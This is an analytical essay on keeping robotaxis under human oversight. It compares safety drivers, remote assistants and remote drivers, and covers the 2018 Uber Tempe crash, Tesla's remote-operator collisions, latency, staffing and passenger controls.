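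Koopman thinks remote staff are a poor substitute for a safety driver wherever the scene changes quickly, because they know less about the situation than someone in the car and a sudden request may leave them no time to catch up. He therefore wants a safety driver in the car wherever neither the computer nor a remote driver can cope. He suspects that companies removed their safety drivers too early, and that describing remote advice as harmless helped them do it. Removing safety drivers can save money, because each car needs its own, while one remote operator might oversee several cars.

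A safety driver can also talk to police and passengers. A police officer can tell her through the window to back out of a closed street, and she can tell a worried passenger why the car has stopped. Without her, the company needs equipment for this. GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026) describes a cabin screen that shows when the car plans to turn right and is waiting for pedestrians, along with controls for contacting support or asking the car to pull over.

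Supporters of safety drivers often add that the driver shares the risk, and so has a reason to prevent a crash that a remote adviser lacks. This argument is good when the danger is hitting a lorry, but weak when it is hitting a pedestrian, which rarely injures anyone inside the car. When an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, its safety driver was unhurt.

Finally, a safety driver is easy to identify after a crash. Police can question her at the scene, check her licence and look for signs of drink or drugs. Koopman contrasts this with a remote assistant in another country, whom investigators might never find. But the driver's presence also makes her easy to blame, even for a failure she had little chance of preventing (the "moral crumple zone").

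### Why good automation makes supervision harder

The main objection is that people are bad at watching a machine that almost never fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial process control. Designers automate what they can and leave a human operator to watch for failures and take over when one occurs. Watching is dull, and the operator gets little practice at taking over, a skill she now needs mostly in abnormal conditions.

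Psychologists call the decline in attention over a long watch the *vigilance decrement*. In a 1948 experiment, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step round a blank clock face for two hours and report the rare times it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour.

*Automation complacency* is a different problem, caused by trust in the car rather than by long periods of monitoring. After weeks in which the car has handled everything, a safety driver learns that nothing goes wrong when she looks away, and she may stop checking even when she is well rested.

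This quickly gets worse as the software improves. For example, a safety driver who spends four hours a shift in city traffic, averaging 15 mph, covers 60 miles. If she has to take over every 10 miles, she does so six times a shift and stays in practice, but if she has to take over only every 10,000 miles, she waits about 167 shifts between takeovers, which is most of a working year.

A safety driver is still useful when a more reliable car makes her less attentive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early car makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles and an alert driver catches 95 per cent of them. One mistake then gets past her every 2,000 miles. A later version makes a mistake every 10,000 miles, but its bored driver catches only half, so one gets past her every 20,000 miles. The road is safer than before, and she still prevents half of the harm. But if the company assumes that she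 still catches 95 per cent, it will expect one uncaught mistake every 200,000 miles, which is ten times the actual distance.

### How long a takeover takes

Even a driver who responds needs time to take over. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies of people taking over from an automated system. Many of the studies used driving simulators. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds. People were slower when they were holding a phone or doing another task that needed their eyes. They were faster when the situation was urgent or when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment.

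At 30 mph a car covers about 13.4 metres a second, so it travels 36 metres, roughly eight car lengths, in the 2.7 seconds before the person does anything. Hard braking then takes about another 13 metres.

Average takeover times hide the slow responses, which are the dangerous ones. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton had 26 people drive a simulator at 70 mph and take back control when prompted, with no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Drivers would not take 25 seconds in an emergency, but the wide range shows that an average describes a group of drivers poorly.

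A safety driver might be faster or slower than these volunteers. She has training, and her employer may require her to keep her hands near the wheel. But in most such experiments, people get a sound or vibration when they need to take over, whereas a car that has misread the road gives no signal. She has to notice the mistake herself, so any time she spends looking elsewhere adds to the 2.7 seconds.

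A quick takeover can also end badly. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on the Tempe crash, counts 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle struck the Uber. In one of the 37, the safety driver hit a parked car while steering away from an oncoming vehicle that had entered the Uber's lane, which was probably better than hitting the oncoming vehicle.

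### The Tempe crash

On March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system was on its second lap of a test route in Tempe. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the safety driver had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode. At 9:58 pm, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cabin video.

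| Seconds before impact | The car | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; the software classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The software changes its classification repeatedly, between "other", vehicle and bicycle, and predicts no collision | Still looking down |
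| 1.5 | The software finds an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer round it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the software begins a plan to slow down gradually | Eyes on the road |
| 0.02 | The ADS disengages, with the car at 39 mph | Turns the steering wheel |

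She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The pedestrian died.

The sensors had detected the woman in plenty of time, but the software failed to interpret what they had detected. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking steadily across the road. Uber also had not designed the system to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

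Uber suppressed the braking deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When the situation called for braking harder than a set limit, the software waited one second so that it could check the hazard or the safety driver could take over. It did not alert her when that second began. If the maximum permitted braking could still prevent a crash after the delay, the car would brake that hard. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, without braking hard to reduce the impact.

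The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, in 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so the real odds were probably somewhat worse.

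The most troubling part of the case for anyone who favours safety drivers is that Uber named the safety driver as its main protection in an emergency, and on that basis ran a car that held back its own brakes. Her presence was supposed to add a layer of safety but in practice replaced two others.

The safety driver was a poor replacement because she was not watching the road. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking at the bottom of the console, and looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been monitoring the car's tablet, but according to its data she had not touched it.

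The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. When the radar first detected the pedestrian, she was about 107 metres away, under street lights, with nothing blocking the view. During an average driver reaction time of 2.7 seconds, the car would have travelled about 53 metres. At the braking rate police estimated for that road, it would then have stopped in another 22 metres, about 30 metres short of her.

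Uber's management made her inattention more likely. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. Managers could check the cabin videos for phone use but did not do so often, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. They still caught 18 safety drivers breaking the phone policy in less than a year, and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's videos before the crash, and in the last quarter of 2017 she had received a reward for her performance.

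The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers poorly and not guarding against their complacency. The other contributing factors it listed were the pedestrian's crossing, probably while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

The criminal case was more one-sided. An Arizona county attorney decided in 2019 that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but a grand jury indicted the safety driver for negligent homicide the next year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

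### Keeping the driver attentive

Defenders of safety drivers can reply that the Tempe crash shows how badly one company ran its programme. Uber changed most of the practices involved before it returned to public roads in December 2018, and we can compare each change with what happened in the car.

Attention monitoring is the safeguard most likely to have prevented the crash. After the crash, Uber installed a camera that detects when the driver has looked away for several seconds, sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor, who reviews the video. The Tempe driver had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes before the crash. The camera should have caught that, and a supervisor would have had time to call her. But the camera cannot detect when a complacent driver is facing the road without thinking about it.

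Uber also went back to two people per car, with the second now acting as a backup observer as well as recording events. Having a colleague in the car makes it much harder for the driver to watch television. But a second person doubles the staff cost, and each may rely on the other to watch the road.

Shorter shifts would have made no difference in Tempe, because the driver had been driving for about 45 minutes when the car hit the pedestrian, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. Uber later cut the driving limit from ten hours to four per shift, with a compulsory break after two. But if attention starts to fade after half an hour, as Mackworth's experiment suggests, two hours without a break is too long. Two trained people could swap seats more often.

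The remaining idea is to give the safety driver something to do. Uber's drivers who worked alone recorded unusual events with one or two touches on the tablet, but that draws the eyes away from the road. It would be better to have the driver say aloud what she expects the car to do next, or drive part of each route, which would also keep up her skills. It is still unclear whether such tasks improve takeovers over months of real shifts.

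Uber introduced these measures together, and at the same time removed the braking delay and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on, so its experience can't show how much any one measure helps. When the NTSB adopted its report in November 2019, Uber was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

Private owners of partly automated cars show what supervision looks like without any of this management. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) analysed interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, both of which the driver has to supervise. It assessed the two systems against the two conditions of meaningful human control, *tracking* and *tracing*. A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant human reasons, such as the driver's wish to stay safe. It meets the tracing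 condition if its actions lead back to a person who understands them and can answer for them.

The systems fell short on tracking when their behaviour did not meet drivers' expectations about safety, for example in bad weather or on roads with poor infrastructure. Tracing depended on the driver and the system. Some users followed the safety rules inconsistently, and their confidence varied, which made it less clear who could fairly answer for the car's behaviour.

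Unlike safety drivers, these people bought the car, were not trained or paid to watch it, and have no supervisor checking where they look. Interviews also record what people say about their driving, which can differ from what they do. The study is therefore poor evidence of how often a professional would miss a hazard, but it does count against the idea that having a person behind the wheel is enough to put the car under meaningful human control.

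### Tesla and Nuro empty the seat

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat of each car, according to Geo News' *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers*. That seat has no pedals, so the employee was a safety monitor rather than a safety driver. Early passengers filmed monitors stopping the car with a button on the central screen, but a monitor could not accelerate out of the way of a lorry. Later in 2025, Tesla moved its Austin monitors to the driver's seat for freeway trips. In the San Francisco Bay Area, it had an employee behind the wheel from the start of its ride service in summer 2025.

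Tesla removed the monitors gradually. It tested cars without them in December 2025 and began offering rides in a few such cars in January, while the rest of the Austin fleet kept its monitors. Observers saw other Teslas following the cars without monitors. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* mentions claims that the monitors had moved to these chase cars, but nobody had officially confirmed the chase cars' purpose. BGR also relays a report that the robotaxi ignores a passenger who pulls on the steering wheel. If so, nobody on board could steer a car without a monitor during a ride.

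The number of Tesla robotaxis running without safety monitors stayed small for some time. In March 2026, Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut* cited Robotaxi Tracker, a website that follows the fleet. The site had counted at most eight cars without monitors, four of which had not appeared for 30 days. It put Tesla's Austin fleet at 37 cars, including those with monitors.

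By August, Tesla seemed to have removed the monitors from all its Austin robotaxis, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026), attributes the evidence to the creator of Robotaxi Tracker, not to Tesla. On September 3, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven more than a million miles without monitors on board, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). That figure comes from Tesla itself and doesn't measure how well the cars drove. It is also far smaller than Waymo's driverless mileage.

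Nuro took longer to remove its safety drivers and did so in a narrower area. The company makes the driving software for Uber's planned robotaxi, which is based on an electric SUV from Lucid. Kothari writes in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch* that more than 100 of these cars had been testing on public roads in the San Francisco area and Houston since January 2026, all with a supervisor in the driver's seat. Uber employees could order rides in them from April. In May, California allowed Nuro to test without a safety driver. According to Electrek, the permission covers two counties at speeds up to 45 mph, day or night.

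Nuro waited another six months before using the permit. On November 24, it announced driverless tests in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale. Engadget's *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis* reports that employees will be the first passengers and that the companies plan to open the service to the public in the first quarter of 2027. They had been aiming for the end of 2026. Nuro's chief operating officer said the company needed to refine the product and obtain its final permits, according to Infobae's *Uber empezó a probar robotaxis sin nadie al volante* (2026). In Houston, the cars still have a human operator behind the wheel.

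Removing safety drivers one area at a time is a sensible response to the vigilance problem. It keeps them while the car needs them often, when they are also most alert, and removes them once their interventions become rare. But a rare intervention can still save a life. Before removing its safety drivers, Nuro ran cars with nobody on board on a closed course in Las Vegas, where they met crossing pedestrians and vehicles that failed to give way. Engineers can stage only the dangers they already know about. To learn what a safety driver adds beyond such tests, a company has to review each intervention on real streets and work out what the car would have done without the driver.

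## The case for remote staff who supervise or drive

A company that removes the safety driver still needs someone to help when the software cannot find a way forward. Remote staff can do this without a person in every car. Someone in a control room can help one robotaxi past a blocked lane and a minute later help another across the country.

Much of the appeal is cost. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about one assistant for every 43 cars.

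Remote staff should also be less tired than safety drivers. A tired Waymo agent can log out, and the system gives her work to someone else, whereas a tired safety driver has to stop the car or carry on. A company can also hire remote staff in other time zones. At 2 am in Phoenix it is 5 pm in Manila, so an agent in the Philippines could cover the American night without working overnight.

A robotaxi stranded in a lane blocks traffic, and on a fast road another vehicle may hit it. If nobody can move it remotely, an employee has to travel to it. Steakley says Tesla allows remote driving so that remote staff can move a car out of a bad position without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it.

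Motional also uses its remote staff's answers to train its software. In 2022, about 90 per cent of the company's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. By March 2026 the share had fallen to about 6 per cent, which Wempe attributes to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance. These are shares of all remote interactions, so they don't show whether the cars now need less help overall.

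### Watching, answering and driving

These are good reasons to have people in a control room, but they don't settle how much authority those people should have. Remote staff could assist a car when it requests help, drive it, or monitor it and step in unasked.

The large American companies mostly do not use remote monitors. Waymo's agents wait for requests. Tesla's operators watch a queue of requests, and the company's software determines which car they connect to. Zoox comes closest to using monitors. Nalevanko writes that its remote staff monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until a car requests help.

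Someone monitoring remotely would be most useful when a car has not recognised that it needs help, as with Waymo's cars in closed lanes. She would probably respond too slowly to save the first car. Drivers taking over from automation need 2.7 seconds on average to respond, and a robotaxi at 65 mph would travel about 78 metres in that time. But if the three robotaxis in the Burlingame roadworks arrived one after another, a person who saw the first could have routed the others off the freeway, since people have time to make decisions about the trip.

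In December 2023, China's transport ministry issued trial guidelines that allowed fully driverless taxis to operate in designated areas with remote safety officers, if the city government agrees. Each officer may supervise at most three cars. Baidu, which runs Apollo Go, had introduced a remote driving service in 2020, in which an operator in a cockpit with a steering wheel and pedals can take over a car through a 5G link. An Apollo Go operator may watch fewer than three cars on a normal day. China has drawn up new rules since the Wuhan stoppage, and the limit may change.

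If each monitor supervised three cars, a fleet of 3,000 would need 1,000 monitors on duty. That is 2,000 fewer people than with a safety driver in every car, but more than fourteen times as many as Waymo had. Monitors would also be prone to the same lapses of attention as safety drivers, and they would have three cars to follow instead of one. If one fault stopped all three cars, as could happen in a mass stoppage like the one in Wuhan, the monitor could drive only one of them at a time.

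Tesla's operators can first change a car's destination, reboot a system, or move the car a short distance forwards or backwards. If none of that works, an operator may request direct control to drive the car at up to 10 mph. The ADS has to grant the request, and Tesla's system checks the connection and the car's condition before it accepts commands.

Waymo's tool for moving stopped cars at 2 mph is much narrower. The agent can only prompt the car to move a short distance onto the shoulder, with the steering at fixed angles. McNamara does not count this as remote driving. He says Waymo has never used remote driving, unlike some American and Chinese competitors. Under Koopman's test, the agent would still be making a driving decision, because a car moving at 2 mph can knock someone over.

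### Driving on a delay

*Latency* is the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the control room. The picture reaches a remote driver late, and then her command reaches the car late. If a child steps out in front of the car, the brakes respond only after both delays and the driver's reaction time.

Senator Edward J. Markey's office collected the companies' figures in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The table doubles each one-way delay to estimate the round trip, except for Motional, which gave a figure for each direction.

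| Company | One-way delay | Round trip | Distance at 30 mph during the round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 200 to 280 ms | 2.7 to 3.8 m |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 ms (median) | 300 ms | 4.0 m |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back | 380 ms | 5.1 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 400 ms | 5.4 m |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 ms (median) | 500 ms | 6.7 m |

Four metres is about the length of a small car. At 10 mph, a car travels only 1.3 metres during a 300-millisecond round trip, and at 2 mph it travels 27 centimetres. The delay is therefore tolerable mainly because Tesla's remote driving and Waymo's shoulder tool are limited to low speeds.

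The worst delays are more worrying than typical ones. May Mobility gave Markey's staff a worst case of 500 milliseconds one way. With that delay in each direction, a round trip would take one second, in which a car at 30 mph travels 13.4 metres. Zoox's worst case was 333 milliseconds.

None of the companies in the table lets its remote staff steer in traffic. Tesla, the only one of the seven companies that described direct remote driving, gave neither an average nor a worst-case figure, though its figures would matter most.

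Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That research, *Teleoperation* (2019) by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues, tested 28 people in a driving simulator. They already drove worse at a latency of about 300 milliseconds, although varying the delay did not consistently make their driving worse. The experiment supports a warning about remote driving at ordinary speeds, but it does not set a latency limit for remote advice. Markey's staff acknowledge that no research or federal standard has set one.

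When remote staff advise a car, they usually add more delay than the network does. Waymo's agents take seconds to answer, so the extra 200 milliseconds for a signal to travel to the Philippines and back makes little difference.

### Joining in the middle

A remote driver who takes over a car also has to work out what is happening around it. Psychologists call this *situation awareness*, which in Mica Endsley's standard account means noticing what is there, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. A safety driver who has been paying attention has done all three before she touches the wheel, while a remote driver has to start from video of a street she may never have seen.

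In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter measured how long people take to understand the traffic around them. They showed 34 people animated clips, one to 20 seconds long, of traffic on a three-lane road. After each clip, the participants placed the surrounding cars on an overhead view and judged whether each was going faster or slower than their own.

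Participants placed the cars more accurately as the clips grew longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, and their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. The study was about drivers who return their attention to an automated car, but the task resembled a remote operator's because participants watched an unfamiliar scene on a monitor. Operators would probably need longer to understand real streets with pedestrians, parked vans and hand signals.

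The experiment is a good reason to limit remote staff to stopped cars. Someone who connects to a moving car will know roughly where the other vehicles are before she knows how fast they are approaching, and she needs to know both to pull out safely. If the car is stopped, she can take her time, and if she is only giving advice, the software can measure the speeds for her.

More cameras would not solve all of this. A remote driver lacks the feel of the car, may not hear someone shouting, and cannot lean forward to look round a parked van or get out to check whether the car will fit through a gap.

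### Tesla's five collisions

Tesla's crash reports are a rare source of information about remote driving on public streets. By October 2026, Tesla had reported five collisions in which a remote operator was moving the car. *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (Electrek, 2026) covers the first three, and *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) adds the two from August.

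| When and where | What happened | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The ADS would not proceed. The operator accelerated, turned left and drove over a kerb into a metal fence | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | The safety monitor requested help with navigation. The operator drove straight on into a construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | The operator was recovering the car from a dead-end street, and it hit a tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph |
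| August 2026, Dallas | The car was between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV. The operator moved it forwards into the SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | The operator drove through an alley between a utility pole and a dumpster, and hit the dumpster | About 1 mph |

None of the cars had a passenger. The July 2025 crash left the safety monitor with minor injuries, according to WIRED's *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes—and the Humans Involved*. The other four caused only property damage, according to the filings.

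Two of the five crashes can be checked against copies of the federal records. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-14043* (2026) reproduces Tesla's account of the barricade crash, in which a "teleoperator took over vehicle control" from the stopped ADS. The field for the type of driver or operator contains "None", so a search of that field for remote drivers would miss the crash. The Houston account, in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15395* (2026), describes the stump as "hidden".

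Until May 2026, Tesla withheld the written accounts as confidential, so outsiders could not find the first two cases. It has listed a remote operator in the proper field for the three later crashes. But Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, an analyst's newsletter, points out that Tesla reported all five to NHTSA with the automated system "verified engaged". Anyone counting crashes by that label would blame the software for collisions that a person caused.

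Latency probably contributed little to the slowest crashes. During a round trip of 300 milliseconds, the car in Dallas, at 0.4 mph, would have moved about 5 centimetres, and the one in the Austin alley about 13. The operators more likely misjudged how much room they had or could not see the obstacle at all. In the two crashes at 8 and 9 mph, the car would have moved just over a metre in the same time, so the delay could have contributed. Noah Goodall, an independent researcher, told WIRED that the first two cases raise questions about how much the operators can see, how sharp the picture is, and how long the delay is.

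It is also unclear whether the cars could still brake for obstacles by themselves while the operators drove. A car moving slowly through an alley should be able to measure its distance from a dumpster. If Tesla turns off automatic braking during remote driving, it is repeating part of Uber's mistake in Tempe.

#### The missing denominator

Companies file crash reports only after a collision, so the data leaves out remote takeovers that ended safely. Lambert is right that every takeover in the data ended in a collision, but that doesn't show how often takeovers end in one. Five collisions would be one in 20 if Tesla's operators had taken over 100 times, but one in 2,000 if they had taken over 10,000 times. Tesla has not published how many times they have, and all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their remote staff intervene.

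The government does not have the figure either. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies need not report how many vehicles they run or how far they drive, and the agency does not adjust its crash counts for fleet size or mileage. Companies must report a crash only if the ADS was in use within the previous 30 seconds and the crash caused a certain amount of damage or injury, so some light scrapes will be missing. Crashes late in a long remote drive might also be missing, if a company considered the ADS to be off by then.

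The total mileage still allows a rough comparison. Motorhead counts 24 crashes of Tesla robotaxis without safety monitors in nearly two million miles up to September 2026. Remote operators were driving in three of them. Because remote driving is a last resort and never exceeds 10 mph, one mile in every hundred is a generous estimate of the operators' share. At that share, they would have had one crash per 6,700 miles, against one per 94,000 for the software. If they drove less, their crash rate was even higher.

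Three crashes are very few to base a rate on, and the comparison is unfair to the operators, who take over only when the car is in an awkward spot, such as a tight alley, where anyone would crash more often. Still, the calculation suggests that remote driving is one of the riskier things a robotaxi does per mile, even if most of the damage so far has been slight. It is also a reason not to raise the speed limit until Tesla publishes how often the takeovers succeed.

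Motorhead found no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox. Both companies say their remote staff don't drive, so this mainly confirms that they work differently from companies with remote drivers. It is not evidence that remote advice is safe.

### How many people a fleet needs

The saving from remote staff depends on the cars not needing help at the same time. The example below uses Waymo's February 2026 figures of 3,000 cars and 70 remote staff, and assumes that all the cars are on the road and all the staff are free to answer. The request rates are also assumptions.

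Suppose each of the fleet's 3,000 cars sends one request an hour and an agent spends 30 seconds on it. The requests then take 90,000 seconds, or 25 hours, of work every hour, so they occupy 25 agents on average. With 70 on duty, a car would rarely have to wait.

Now suppose something makes the streets harder to read, and each car sends four requests an hour that take 60 seconds each. The cars then send 12,000 requests an hour, which is 720,000 seconds of work, enough to occupy 200 people. The 70 people on duty can answer only 4,200, so the queue grows by 7,800 requests an hour, or 130 a minute. After ten minutes, 1,300 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait more than 18 minutes for an agent.

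On these assumptions the queue grows without limit, but in a real fleet it would level off, because a car waiting for an answer would not send new questions. If each car needs an answer after every 15 minutes of driving and cannot move until it gets one, the queue would level off with only about 1,050 cars driving and nearly 1,900 stopped in the street waiting for answers.

The 70 people can keep up on average if the fleet needs less than 84 seconds of staff time per car per hour, though waits become common as the average approaches that limit. Waymo's margin could be larger, because some cars are always parked or charging and the software resolves most requests before an agent answers. It could also be smaller, because the 70 include the team that deals with collisions and the police.

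On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation in San Francisco cut power to about 130,000 customers, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm this. Waymo said a few days later that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited too long for an answer and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service that evening.

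Questions to remote staff cause almost no trouble on an ordinary day, but during the power cut they led cars to block junctions when the city most needed clear streets. The cars could have handled many of those junctions without help. Waymo responded by giving its software information about power cuts, so that the cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. This reduces the number of questions and moves authority back to the car, and it is more practical than keeping hundreds of spare staff for a rare emergency.

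To handle a surge in requests, Zoox tracks how busy its remote staff are and will bring in more people, move requests to another centre, or make fewer robotaxis available. Taking cars out of service limits new requests but doesn't help a car that is already stuck. A second centre helps if the first one has a fire drill, but much less if a city-wide event has filled both queues. Regulators could ask companies to test the whole system and show how long their cars wait when a large part of the fleet requests help at once.

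### The people in the control room

About half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines, and they sometimes assist cars on American streets they have never driven. Waymo employs them through outside vendors. They need a licence that the Philippine authorities recognise, a clean driving record and good English, and Waymo trains them in local American road rules. Only staff in the United States handle collisions and other emergencies.

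Markey's staff object that someone who influences a car on American roads should hold an American driving licence. Of the seven companies, only Waymo has a large share of remote staff without one. A licence shows that its holder once passed a test on the rules, but it is a rough measure of whether someone can judge a scene on a screen. Motional exempts a few employees who cannot get a licence because of a physical disability. This seems right, since a person who can't press a pedal may still be able to tell whether a lane is closed.

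Markey's office also asks in its report whether the agent in the Austin school bus case had an American licence. That agent was in Michigan, so moving all the work to the United States would not have prevented the mistake. It would be more useful to test all agents, wherever they work, on the rules relevant to the questions they will receive. The case for requiring a licence is much stronger for remote driving, and Tesla requires its operators to have held a US licence for at least three years.

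Time pressure affects staff in every country. Waymo judges its agents by correctness and handling time, and Motional measures how long they take to connect and resolve a request. Speed can improve safety, because a waiting car may be blocking an ambulance. But an agent who knows her manager is timing her has a reason to answer before she has looked at everything, and the pressure is worst when requests have queued up and the scenes are unfamiliar. Waymo also withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake, until she has retrained. This protects people on the road from an agent who has misunderstood something, but it also puts the most visible penalty on someone who had no part in designing the question or setting the pace.

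Long shifts weaken the argument that remote staff are fresh. Tesla's operators typically spend 7.5 hours a shift at their desks, and May Mobility's spend just under seven. Interiano writes that Aurora's remote specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days in a row, with breaks away from their desks. A remote specialist in the eleventh hour of a night shift is not obviously more alert than a safety driver.

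The hardest part of the job, morally, is moving a car near people the operator may not be able to see. The Houston operator hit a stump that was hidden from view, and a person could have been in the same blind spot. Passengers can also be out of sight. Motional protects their privacy by giving its agents no access to the cameras or microphones inside the car, but this means an agent can't see if someone is halfway out of the door. Agents share none of the danger, so their caution has to come partly from the company's rules.

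Those rules should make it easy for a remote driver to refuse to drive. If she cannot see enough, she should leave the car where it is and send for a colleague, even if the passenger is annoyed and the street stays blocked for another 20 minutes. She can do that only if the company has someone nearby to send and does not count the delay against her.

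## What passengers and people at the scene should be able to decide

People in and around a robotaxi can see the street directly, and a bad decision can injure them. But companies give them less authority over the car than they give control room staff.

### What passengers can do now

A Waymo passenger taps a screen to start the ride, and can adjust the temperature and seats, play music or call support. If she taps "Pull over", the car looks for a safe place to stop and ends the ride early. Waymo's *In-car features* lists these options and adds that "all other controls are off-limits". She can also change the destination or add stops, according to a company statement in Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*. Fortune (2017) described an earlier, similar set of controls in Waymo's minivans, a console with four buttons for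 starting the ride, pulling over, working the locks and getting help.

Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, and Zoox's robotaxi have similar controls. The details below come from Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) and Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025), except those about Waymo's doors, which come from a spokesperson's statement to The Daily Dot.

| Service | Asking the car to stop | Getting out before the destination |
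|---|---|---|
| Waymo | "Pull over" on the screen or in the app | Pull the door handle twice, once to unlock the door and once to open it |
| Tesla Cybercab | "Pull Over" on the screen or in the app, or a STOP button in the ceiling | Open the door from the screen after the car stops. In immediate danger, pull the door lever fully up, and the car will stop in its lane |
| Zoox | "Pull Over" on the screen, after which support staff call to confirm | Support staff help to open the doors once the car has parked somewhere safe. An emergency handle works if they can't be reached |

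Most of these controls only let passengers make a request. Tesla's door lever comes closest to a veto, though on a highway the car may still pull over instead of stopping at once. None of the three companies lets a passenger choose a lane, a speed or a gap in traffic. Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Rules* forbid passengers from using the steering wheel in cars that still have one.

The company can also end a ride that the passenger wants to continue. *Waymo's Solution After Cutting A Ride Short*, from Benzinga, describes a ride that Waymo halted because of a planned protest. Support staff told the passenger to find another ride, "probably Uber or Lyft".

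### How much more say they should have

A passenger may know about an emergency before anyone else does. In December 2025, a woman on her way to a San Francisco hospital gave birth in the back of a Waymo. The car detected "unusual activity", and a remote assistant called her and then 911, according to Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*. A passenger with chest pains can change the destination to a hospital, but she has to find one in an app. A single button for rerouting to a hospital would be an easy improvement.

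A passenger may also notice a danger that the software has missed. Elliot Slade, whose Waymo sped up among construction signs, could see that something was wrong when no remote assistant was watching. A "Pull over" button is poorly suited to this, because a car that hasn't recognized that a lane is closed may keep driving in it while looking for somewhere to stop. A better control would let the passenger report a danger, and the car would then slow gently and send its camera images to a remote assistant. A false alarm would usually delay the trip by a few seconds.

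A robotaxi passenger chooses the destination and accepts the terms of service, but nobody asks her whether the car should cross the centre line to pass some cones. Passengers in ordinary taxis don't approve each manoeuvre either, but they can tell the driver to slow down. If getting into a robotaxi counts as consent to how it drives, the passenger needs a practical way to withdraw that consent during the ride.

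Harassment is a harder case. In a 2024 help page, Waymo advised passengers who feel threatened to call 911 and said the car may stay where it is until police arrive. A passenger might much prefer the car to drive off. It can't force its way through people standing in front of it, but if the road is clear, it could offer to take her to a busy, well-lit place.

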